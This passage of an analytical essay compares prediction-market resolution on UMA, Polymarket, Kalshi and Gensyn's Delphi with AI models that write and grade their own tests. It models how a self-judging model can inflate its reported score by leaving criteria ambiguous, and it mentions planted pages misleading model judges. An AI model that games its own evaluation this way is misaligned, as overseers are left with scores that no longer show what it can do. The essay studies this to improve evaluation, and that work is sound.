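UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so it has no way to identify winning voters who were wrong and slash them. If a group captures the vote, UMA slashes the honest minority instead and gives their slashed tokens to the voters who cheated.

The traders have no better recourse. Another vote would go to the same token holders, and the contract pays out the collateral on a captured answer just as it would on an honest one. UMA has an emergency procedure that can bypass the vote, but designed it for internal failures such as a fault in the voting software. Polymarket can refund the losers, but the company then bears the cost and the voters keep their gains. Recovering those gains requires a judge outside the vote. The layered systems discussed under escalation are built around such a judge.

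The rule also rewards voters for predicting the majority, which gives large holders influence beyond their own tokens. In March 2026 Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that on 29 March the price of "Yes" began climbing towards 96.5 percent without fresh news, after a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote had announced a "Yes" on Discord.

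Polymarket then issued a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to "No". Keeping committed votes secret does little if a large voter announces one. The episode also fits the rewards-based account of the Ukraine market, because voters followed Polymarket's clarification while they could still change their votes.

### Would a corrupt vote destroy the token?

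UMA's main answer, that attackers would ruin their own investment, depends on how far the token's price would fall. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* first assumes it would fall to zero, but adds that this is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could likely sell their tokens for something afterwards.

The argument is strongest against an outsider. Newly staked tokens raise the total, so someone starting with none would need about 37 million tokens to hold 65 percent alongside the existing 20 million. At $0.51 each, these would cost about $19 million, even if buying that many did not push up the price. A 5 percent fall in the token's price would then wipe out the $950,000 profit. For a group of existing voters with 13 million tokens, the price would have to fall 14 percent to wipe it out.

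The deterrent is much weaker against a single voter whose vote decides a close result. Someone with 2 million tokens, a tenth of the stake, has about $1 million to lose, so the token price would have to fall by 93 percent to cancel the same profit. All token holders share the damage from a corrupt vote, including those who voted honestly, while the profit goes to whoever held the shares.

The deterrent also shrinks as the token gets cheaper. According to Nethermind, a blockchain engineering firm, UMA's original rule was to keep the cost of buying 51 percent of the tokens above the profit from corrupting the vote. The rule measured that profit by the collateral in UMA's own financial contracts, so it did not count Polymarket's collateral, which sits in Polymarket's contracts. CryptoSlate reports that in March 2025 the pseudonymous founder of the data site DefiLlama pointed out that 51 percent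 of UMA's market value was $63 million, while Polymarket held $120 million. By May 2026, UMA's whole market value had fallen to about $46 million.

These totals overstate the danger to any one market, since an attacker can profit only from shares in markets that reach a vote. But more markets now reach a vote. UMA's voters decided 354 Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to Devor. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of 230 disputed contracts in April, with more than $1 billion in trading volume.

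### Voters with money in the market

Many UMA token holders also trade on Polymarket, whose website calls them "an impartial arbiter". *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result.

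Devor, writing for Barron's, found such conflicts far more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had decided over four months, 36 (72 percent) had voters with active bets on the outcome. Sampling error on 50 markets is about 12 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between 72 percent and 20 percent. The two analyses must have covered different periods, matched wallets differently or counted different things as a stake. Either figure could be too low, because a voter can bet through an account that nobody has linked to the voting wallet.

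In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted for the outcome that would pay them. That alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who thinks the answer is "No" will both bet on "No" and vote for it. A better test would compare voters with and without bets on the same question, or look at what bettors do when new evidence contradicts their bets.

Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, replied that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Researchers could check this by removing the conflicted votes and seeing whether the winning answer still reached the threshold. But this would miss any influence those voters had on others, which the market on Trump and Xi suggests can be considerable.

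Even a modest bet can be worth more than a voter loses to slashing for a wrong vote. A voter with 2 million tokens loses about $1,000, and one with 10,000 tokens loses about $5. These penalties are too small to support Polymarket's defence that slashing gives voters a strong reason to be accurate whatever bets they hold.

Voting power is also concentrated. The *Journal* found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of it in most disputes. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of all the tokens ever voted in Polymarket disputes. A few large holders who vote the same way, with or without coordinating, can therefore supply most of the 65 percent needed.

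Some voters openly defend voting on markets in which they hold positions. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to doing so regularly. He told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because people who have bet on a question have usually read its rules closely, while a disinterested holder of 1,000 tokens avoids a penalty of only about 50 cents by getting the answer right. But traders can already share what they know by posting evidence during the debate, without having a vote.

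A ban on voting on a market while holding a position in it would be hard to enforce while both voters and traders are anonymous. The problem also exists outside crypto. a16z crypto compares UMA with the committees that decide whether a company or country has defaulted, which determines whether credit default swaps pay out. Major participants in the swaps market sit on these committees, and critics have accused them of similar conflicts of interest.

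### Tampering with the source

An attacker who can change the source does not need to influence the voters. According to a16z crypto, one contract on territorial control in Ukraine was to resolve based on a particular online map, and someone allegedly edited the map to affect the outcome. A voter who followed the rules would have had to accept the edited map.

In the best-documented case from 2026, Polymarket reportedly resolved bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures, according to Euronews (2026). One user who had bet heavily on a reading above 21°C, when the consensus was 18°C, made almost €30,000.

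It happened again on 15 April, when the airport's temperature reading suddenly rose above those elsewhere in Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22°C collected $21,398, and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause for the rise. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month.

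Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor's data. A rumour that someone had used a hair dryer remained unverified in late April. The physical findings make tampering likely, but large winnings alone do not show that the winners were responsible.

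The condition for economic security applies here too, but the relevant cost is that of changing the source. Reaching a sensor beside an airport and warming it for a few minutes may cost very little, while the two winning users made more than $50,000 between them. A larger penalty for false votes would not have helped, because under a rule that makes the sensor's reading decisive, a vote for the altered reading is correct.

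Following the advice to name one exact source reduces arguments about meaning, but it also tells an attacker what to alter. A rule could instead wait for data that the agency has checked, or use the median reading from three weather stations, so that an attacker would have to alter at least two. Either would slow the payout or make the rule longer. Similarly, if somebody alters the shop's returns policy before the model writes the test, every answer can match its reference and still be wrong. A model that judges from web pages can also be misled by planted pages.

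Adding data sources does not help when traders can move the thing being measured. Liu and colleagues cite research by Dai, Jia and Yu on markets that settle on Chainlink's price data, where traders can profit by pushing an asset's price up or down just before the deadline. The price feed then reports a real price, and other feeds would report much the same one. Averaging the price over a longer interval makes the tactic more expensive, because the trader has to keep the price up or down for longer.

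## What changes when the author of a test is also its judge

Traders who want a prediction market to resolve falsely have to win over the voters or alter the source used to resolve it. When one model writes, takes and judges a test, no one has to win over the judge, because its own score is already at stake. By writing the criteria, the model also determines how much is left to the judge's interpretation. Economists study a similar problem in incomplete contracts.

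### Who decides what a contract leaves out

Formal models of contracts once assumed that the parties write down everything that could happen. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, objects that actual contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman began to ask who has the right to decide about the missing things. They called this right the residual control right and argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. Hart later developed the theory with John Moore.

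His main example is a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The contract cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract permits high-ash coal and the plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine's owner can deliver it or demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it would now choose which coal to burn.

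Even detailed rules can still leave gaps. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education, but Hart and two colleagues argued that the contracts leave much unspecified about the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking any term.

Resolution criteria, like contracts, leave some cases open, and the judge has the right to decide them. The market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit did not define "suit," so UMA's voters decided what counted as one. Those voters had not written the rule, so they could not have left the gap on purpose. An author who will also be the judge could leave a gap deliberately, then settle it after seeing the answers.

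A designer who rewards an AI model for certain actions offers it a kind of contract, and no designer can specify the right reward for every situation. In contracts between people, law and custom supply terms that the parties forgot. A court would probably not let a mine deliver coal mixed with gravel just because the contract never mentioned gravel. An AI system's objective lacks these implied terms unless somebody builds them in. When a model judges its own test, it decides what the missing terms are, and its score depends on that decision.

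A manager's approval may not change much. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, borrows a distinction between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. If the shop's manager approves the score of 94 without reading the questions, the model has made every decision behind that score.

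### A toy model of an interested judge

A simple hypothetical model illustrates how much this power could raise the reported pass rate. Suppose a system truly succeeds in a share *p* of cases and the criterion is ambiguous in a share *a*, with ambiguity equally common among successes and failures. If an interested judge passes every ambiguous case and decides the rest correctly, the reported pass rate is *p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

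The excess, *a*(1 − *p*), consists of failures that the ambiguous wording allows the judge to pass. With *p* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.1, the excess is 5 points. An author who raises *a* to 0.4 increases it to 20 points without improving the system.

| True success rate | Reported, *a* = 0.1 | Reported, *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 58% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 88% |

Weak systems gain the most because they have more failures to excuse. Ambiguity therefore also makes the gaps between systems look smaller. When *a* is 0.4, two systems that are 50 points apart appear to be 30 points apart.

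Assuming that ambiguity is spread evenly may understate the effect, because difficult cases are probably harder both to answer and to write a rule for. If 80 percent of the ambiguous cases were failures, an *a* of 0.1 would add 8 points instead of 5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that includes the toy model as a special case. If a system's true accuracy is *p*, and the judge accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the expected score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The toy judge has *s* = 1 and *f* = *a*. A judge that also rejects some right answers can report a score that is too low. If it accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, it overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75 percent and underrates those above.

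### Vague criteria without a motive

A test can end up with vague criteria even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model drafts 20 versions of a 100-question test, and an engineer keeps the version on which the system scores highest. The true success rate is 50 percent on every version, but the ambiguous share ranges from 5 percent in the tightest draft to 40 percent in the loosest. Expected scores then range from 52.5 to 70, while chance typically moves a score by about 5 points. The engineer will usually keep one of the vaguest drafts and may never notice why it scored so well. Training that rewards high scores can have the same effect, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

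*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares delegation to managers with delegation to artificial agents. In the classical theory, managers let shareholders down because they prefer leisure, perquisites or a bigger empire. According to the paper, an artificial agent has no such interests, but its results can still differ from what its principal wanted.

There is also evidence that judges become more generous when they have more to decide. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models grade answers to Taiwanese examination questions. Removing the detailed marking criteria from twelve of the questions, while keeping the official answers, made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answers too, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, even though nothing in the experiment rewarded leniency. Agreement between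 judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a measure where 1 means they are interchangeable.

The incentive to write vague criteria depends on how people use the scores. A developer who wants to know which of two versions is better will want precise criteria, because vague ones shrink the difference between their scores. But a developer who needs one version to clear a pass mark has a reason to keep the criteria vague.

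### The missing opponent

Besides posting a bond, a trader who loses to a bad verdict can complain to regulators, the courts or the public, as *It's Not on the House*, an article on ambiguous contracts by the law firm Steptoe, points out. The traders who lost on Strategy's bitcoin sale sued. The shop's test has no losing side to challenge a bad verdict in any of these ways.

The well-known market disputes became public because losing traders complained. A self-scored test with equally vague criteria might produce no complaints, so a lack of complaints is little evidence that its verdicts are right.

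In other respects the self-scored test is the safer of the two. A language model holds no UMA tokens and has no bet to protect. Outsiders cannot make $30,000 by getting one answer about a returns policy marked right, so they have little reason to bribe the judge or warm a sensor. The test also has no losing traders to challenge correct verdicts in the hope of a better result.

But the score may still decide whether training reinforces the model's behaviour or whether a company releases the model. The company, which usually chooses the judge, then has an interest in the result even if the model has none.

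Kalshi, which seems to be the closest market parallel, writes and resolves its own contracts but is not scored on them. A contract on the Super Bowl measures the outcome of the game, and Kalshi's traders can complain to its regulator. UMA voters who bet on the questions they decide are takers and judges, but they do not write the rules. The parallel would be close if Kalshi bet against its customers on contracts it wrote and resolved, and no customer could object. The market record therefore shows what can go wrong when two of these roles are combined, but not how often things go wrong when one system writes, takes and judges the test.

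Economists have designed a contract in which the opposing party, rather than a judge, does most of the checking. Hart describes a mechanism by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which a coal mine's manager states her cost of supplying coal and a power plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and is offered a price halfway between her figure and the plant's lower one. If she accepts, she shows that she lied, because she would lose money at that price if her stated cost were true. The plant then collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine instead. Because she can foresee this, she should state her true cost from the start.

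In 2017 Hart knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism, and he concluded that people are not rational enough for it. UMA's bonds and challenges resemble the first half of the mechanism, but UMA settles challenges by a vote instead of the second half, a choice that reveals the truth. A self-scored model has neither half, since it has no money to forfeit and nobody to challenge it.

### Programs and proofs

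The most serious objection to this argument is that many tests leave the judge nothing to interpret. When a program runs the model's code against fixed inputs and compares the outputs, or a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof, *a* is close to zero and the judge's interests hardly matter.

With a good answer key, the choice of judge makes little difference, even when the judge is a language model. Lin found that when judges had the full marking scheme, the answer being graded explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of judge explained 0.2 percent. Neither model family favoured its own answers. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that many judges favour their own answers even on objective criteria, if a model applies the criteria instead of a program.

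Lin's result depends on who wrote the key. The official answers, where they existed, came from an examination board with no stake in any model's score. The shop's "30 days" also left the judge little to decide, and it was incomplete. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that criteria models write for themselves do persistently worse than human-written ones, and that more computation does not close the gap.

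Programs and proofs have the same weakness, because somebody still chooses what to run or prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines what a checked proof certifies. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. One problem required proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but its formal version left out the second part. Automated checks of about 10,000 problems, across 13 versions of five benchmarks, raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the computer could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement.

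These defects can help or hurt the taker. A missing requirement makes a problem easier, while a mistranslation can make it impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects both raised and lowered reported scores. The risk is greater when the taker writes the formal statement, because it can replace a hard problem with an easy one.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that only about 43 percent of its proved formal statements captured the actual problem. The estimate is rough because it is based on one person's check of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer was 129, one formal statement said only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. This is true and easy to prove, but it has nothing to do with the problem.

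Asking another language model to compare the two versions helps, but not enough. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a case in which a model judged a formal statement about the zeros of certain functions to be faithful. The statement's assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid but worthless. They then tested judges on 471 statements, of which 289 were wrong, some deliberately. GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of the wrong ones, a false-positive rate of about 10 percent, and Opus 4.6 accepted 72, or 25 percent.

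Mei and Douglas's own method adds mechanical checks to the model's judgement. One computes both sides of an equation at sample points. Another hides the conclusion and tests whether the proof still works, which would mean the proof never depended on the conclusion. With these checks, the method let through only 5 wrong statements, but it also flagged 45 percent of the correct ones, which someone then has to review.

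Developers can also supply the missing opponent by having a model attack the test. *SWE-Proof*, a benchmark in which language models repair software and prove the repair correct, does this for its formal specifications. An auditing model tries to write code that passes the proof check but that a reader of the original bug report would call wrong. The auditor's complaints count as verdicts only after someone has checked them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the audit cleared 2,997 of 3,002 specifications. This is strong evidence that careful specifications can resist attack, though a more capable attacker might find more flaws.

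### People also mark their own work

Teachers write and mark their own examinations, and programmers write tests for their own code. This is compatible with Hart's theory, in which someone has to hold the control rights and it is sometimes efficient for one party to hold them all. A mine manager who needs the power plant's permission for every improvement has less incentive to look for them. Similarly, a test author who is also the judge knows what they meant by each question and can fix a bad one in minutes.

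Hart and his colleagues judged private provision by how much harm a drop in quality would do and whether competition would discourage it. They favoured private rubbish collection but found the case for private maximum-security prisons weak. The same reasoning supports self-scoring for the shop's early drafts, where a mistake costs one refund and customers will soon report it, but not as the only test before a company releases a model that could do serious harm.

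The comparison with people is also limited, because a teacher is not usually graded by her own exam, and a programmer's colleagues and users find bugs that the programmer's tests missed. A model can also apply the same mistaken reading to thousands of answers before anyone checks them.

### Correcting for a known bias

If the judge's bias is predictable, evaluators should be able to correct for it. In the toy model, a reported rate *r* gives a true rate of (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.4, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.50 again, and the shop's 94 percent would become 90 percent.

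To estimate *a*, people have to mark a sample of the answers the judge marked. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such answers can be enough to place the true rate within a range of ten points if the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones. Marking that many is a modest amount of work for a large test.

The correction fails when the judge passes everything, because *a* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly concludes that if a judge monitoring customer-service agents reports no faults, reweighting its reports cannot recover the true number of faults, and that only independent human data can.

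A correction can also mislead when the bias differs between the systems being compared. Suppose system A truly succeeds 50 percent of the time with *a* at 0.1, and system B 45 percent of the time with *a* at 0.4. If an evaluator measures the bias on A and applies the same correction to both, A comes out at 50 percent and B at 63. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions, where a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one judge's performance was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's.

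An author who is also the judge can change *a* with every new draft, so a correction measured on one version of the test may not fit the next. To keep the correction accurate, people must mark a fresh sample for each version, which brings back some of the human work the shop wanted to avoid.

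## How accurately language models resolve market questions

Prediction markets let researchers study a language model acting only as a judge. People write the questions and trade on the answers, and the model has no score at stake. Researchers can compare its verdicts with those of UMA or Kalshi.

### A judge chosen before trading opens

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, argues for such judges in the a16z crypto article. He proposes that the creator of a contract specify the exact version of a language model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. The creator would record these choices on a blockchain, where traders could read them before trading and nobody could alter them later. After the event, the model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

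Hall wants a resolution mechanism to resist manipulation, get most answers right, let traders know in advance how it works, and favour nobody. His case for language models is strongest on the last two, because a model has no stake in the outcome and a recorded prompt rules out later clarifications. Gensyn, which builds AI-judged markets, adds in *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* that if terms can change after people have traded, prices partly reflect guesses about how the platform will behave. But fixed terms also prevent anyone from repairing a bad rule once trading starts. If the contract on Zelensky's suit had named a model instead of UMA's voters, the model would still have had to decide what counts as a suit.

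Hall argues that manipulating a model's verdict would take more resources and be less certain to work than bribing a voter or editing a map, because an attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or poison its training data long in advance. He concedes that planting stories in smaller outlets might be feasible, and that models misread articles, invent facts and apply criteria inconsistently. If every contract creator chose a different model and prompt, traders would struggle to compare contracts. People would still have to decide which models to trust and what to do about an obviously wrong verdict, so he recommends starting with low-stakes contracts.

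Hall's reply to the problem of errors is that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its known habits. That may be fair to traders who know the habits, but it makes the price less useful as a forecast, because the price then reflects both the event's probability and traders' beliefs about the ruling. Hall makes the same complaint about unreliable resolution, which he says turns prices into a "murky mix" of the two.

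The article's publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in AI-settled markets. It led two funding rounds for Gensyn, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). The article carries a notice that its views are not the firm's, and Hall discloses that he advises technology companies and blockchain protocols.

### AI verdicts on real money

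At least one platform, Gensyn's Delphi, already uses language models to resolve real-money markets. It launched in April 2026, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes it as open for trading. The arrangement resembles Hall's, except that winners share a pool instead of receiving a fixed dollar per contract. A market's creator picks the model and writes the prompt in advance, and traders can see both, along with the data sources.

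According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide to the platform's test version, the creator has 24 hours after the market closes to run the prompt, paste in the model's response and select the outcome it indicates. A creator who misses the deadline forfeits the money used to start the market, and the traders get refunds.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two kinds of model. Commercial models can search the web, but rerunning one may give a different output, so traders have to trust the market's creator to paste what the model produced. Anyone can rerun the open models on Gensyn's software and check that the output matches, but these models have no web access, so the creator looks up the facts and adds them to the prompt. In Gensyn's example, a market on whether oil will exceed $120, the creator enters a price of $107. The check would succeed even if that price were wrong, because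 it confirms only that the model processed the figure it received.

The market's creator also keeps a position in it and earns 1.5 percent of its trading volume. Even if the model is neutral, the creator writes its prompt and supplies its evidence, and may gain more from one answer than another. The guide to the test version includes no procedure for challenging a verdict. Gensyn also offers some partner markets a service in which outside firms run the open model. This would reduce the conflict of interest if those firms also fetched the data.

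The larger platforms still rely on people. UMA's voters settle twice-disputed questions on Polymarket, and Kalshi's staff settle questions on Kalshi. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes a planned oracle for subjective questions that would combine AI models with several data providers and order-book data. According to UMA (2025), the bot it built to answer Polymarket's questions only published recommendations, while human proposers posted the bonds.

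### Agreement with UMA's results

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models reach the same results as UMA on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that had since resolved. They asked five models with web search to give the correct resolution under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
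|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three models differ by only four markets, too few to rank them. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer across runs more often than the standard version, but matched UMA's resolutions less often. Standard GPT-4o changed its answer between runs in 36 percent of the markets. A Delphi creator using a model this inconsistent could rerun the prompt until they got a favourable answer, then paste only that one.

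These figures measure agreement with UMA's results, which can themselves be wrong. In the Ukraine minerals market, a model that correctly found no deal would have been marked wrong. If UMA were right in 95 percent of markets with two possible answers, a model that agreed with it 90 percent of the time could be right in anywhere from 85 to 95 percent of them, depending on how many of UMA's mistakes it shared. Wen and colleagues hope that models could reduce bias and manipulation in UMA's voting, but a model that corrected bad votes would score lower on this test.

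Many of the markets may never have reached a binding vote. The sample includes any resolved market with at least one dispute, but on Polymarket, a market goes to a binding vote only after a second dispute. Wen and colleagues describe the typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. In such a market, nobody challenged the second proposal, perhaps because the first was disputed only for coming too early. These cases should be easier to judge than those that divided the voters.

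Web search could also have given the models the answers. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but they describe no filter to enforce this. A search could return a later article reporting how the market resolved, or an older page updated since. A judge in real use would not have this help, because it would have to answer before anyone could report the result. Even a strict date filter could let in Polymarket's prices, which reflect what traders expect the voters to decide.

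### Accuracy on Kalshi's questions

Kota used ordinary Kalshi questions and gave every model the same evidence. The 1,189 questions came from markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than the day after the market resolved. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B then answered "Yes" or "No" and stated their confidence. (The results tables call the first model GPT-4o, so it is unclear which OpenAI model took part.)

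DeepSeek matched Kalshi's own resolution on 82.4 percent of the questions, the OpenAI model on 82.3 percent and Llama on 81.2 percent. A majority vote of the three matched on 82.9 percent, and a vote weighted by confidence on 83.4 percent. Always answering "No" would have matched on 59 percent. The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by only about 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests he reports compare other pairs of systems.

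An error rate of 17 percent is high for a market. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a "Yes" contract on an event that had certainly happened would be worth 83 cents. UMA requires the human proposers on its approved list to have been right more than 95 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because proposers choose which questions to answer and when, while Kota's models had to answer all of them. Those models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current one would probably do better.

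Accuracy varied widely by subject. These are the categories with at least 20 questions:

| Category | Questions | Best single model | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Mentions (whether someone uses a given word) | 52 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
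| Politics | 311 | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The models did well on sports and elections, where official results exist and many outlets report them. Among the large categories, the vote helped most in politics. In elections it did worse than the best single model, because two mistaken models sometimes outvoted a correct one. This comparison favors the single models, though, since nobody would have known beforehand which one would be best in each category. The figures for the smaller categories are also imprecise. With 50 questions, the 58 percent for companies could easily be off by 14 points.

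The low crypto score probably reflects the search tool more than the models' judgement. Kota points out that a price database can show whether bitcoin was above $80,000 on a given day, while a web search may return commentary, forecasts and prices from other days. For such questions, UMA's bot writes a short program that fetches the price from an exchange.

### Earlier figures from Chainlink and UMA

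Kota cites higher accuracy figures for two earlier systems. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system built on GPT-4o correctly resolved 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The system scored 99.7 percent on sports, 85.0 on cryptocurrency and 84.3 on politics. Kota reproduces these figures accurately and gives two reasons they may be too high. Chainlink tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, which tend to get plenty of press coverage, and it did not exclude events that GPT-4o might have learned about in training.

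Chainlink's system had the most trouble with questions involving time. It struggled to count events over a period, as in a question about whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and to work out which of two announcements came first. Rewriting the questions with explicit dates improved its accuracy.

Kota writes in his introduction that UMA's bot is about 90 percent accurate at roughly half a cent per resolution, but he later puts its overall accuracy at about 78 percent. The UMA page he cites gives no figure for accuracy or cost. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) does report the 78 percent figure, along with about 95 percent when early and ambiguous cases are excluded.

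The lower figure better indicates how the bot would perform as a judge, since a judge also has to handle early and ambiguous cases. Even that figure reflects some human help, because the bot ran only after a person had proposed an answer, a sign that evidence probably existed. UMA concludes that AI should propose answers and people should decide.

The bot also checks its answers against Polymarket's prices. If the price implies at least 85 percent confidence in the opposite outcome, the bot rejects its own answer and tries again. UMA presents this check as a way to catch bad data, but it weakens the neutrality that Hall values. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* defines a neutral verdict as one that depends on the truth and the state of the world, never on who has bet what. A trader who pushed the price of a false outcome to 85 cents could make the bot withhold a correct answer. Chainlink's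 planned use of order-book data could create a similar weakness.

### Why more judges add little

Three judges should outperform one if they make different mistakes. If each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.82, the majority would be right 91 percent of the time, but Kota's majority vote reached only 82.9 percent.

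It fell short because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.53 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

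All three models gave the same answer to 978 questions, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on only about seven questions. Voting cannot correct errors that all three models share, so even perfectly choosing between them when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to only 90.4 percent.

Adding similar judges would not help much either. By a standard formula for averages, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. When *r* is 0.6, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above 1.7.

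The models probably made some of the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. The search returned ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024 but no index values. The index did rise above that level, but all three models answered "No" because no source reported it. Models that ran their own searches might have shared fewer such mistakes.

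Kota attributes other errors to a common pattern of reasoning. For example, on a question about whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models noticed this but answered "No" because no source stated that the bill had become law.

In all four of his examples of shared mistakes, the three models answered "No" when the truth was "Yes". Four chosen examples don't establish a general tendency, but if one exists, traders could exploit it by buying "No" on events likely to get little coverage. Gensyn likewise warns that an AI judge is cheap to attack when its errors follow a pattern, because an attacker can plan a bet around them.

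Kota also had the models debate. After answering separately, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. The result was right on 76.1 percent of questions, worse than any model working alone. He attributes this to models abandoning the right answer after reading confident but mistaken arguments. In earlier research on arithmetic, debate raised accuracy from about 70 to 95 percent. He says debate worked better there because a model can check each step of a calculation.

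His own counts do not support that explanation. Reading the other models' arguments changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two cannot explain why the debate got about 87 fewer questions right than the weighted vote. The final scores imply that each model was right on only 75 or 76 percent of questions before the debate began, compared with 81 or 82 percent when working alone. Something else must have lowered accuracy in that run, perhaps a difference in the prompts. Disagreement between the models was more useful than the debate itself. Kota treats it as a warning and uses it to decide which cases to refer to people.

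### Planted articles and hidden instructions

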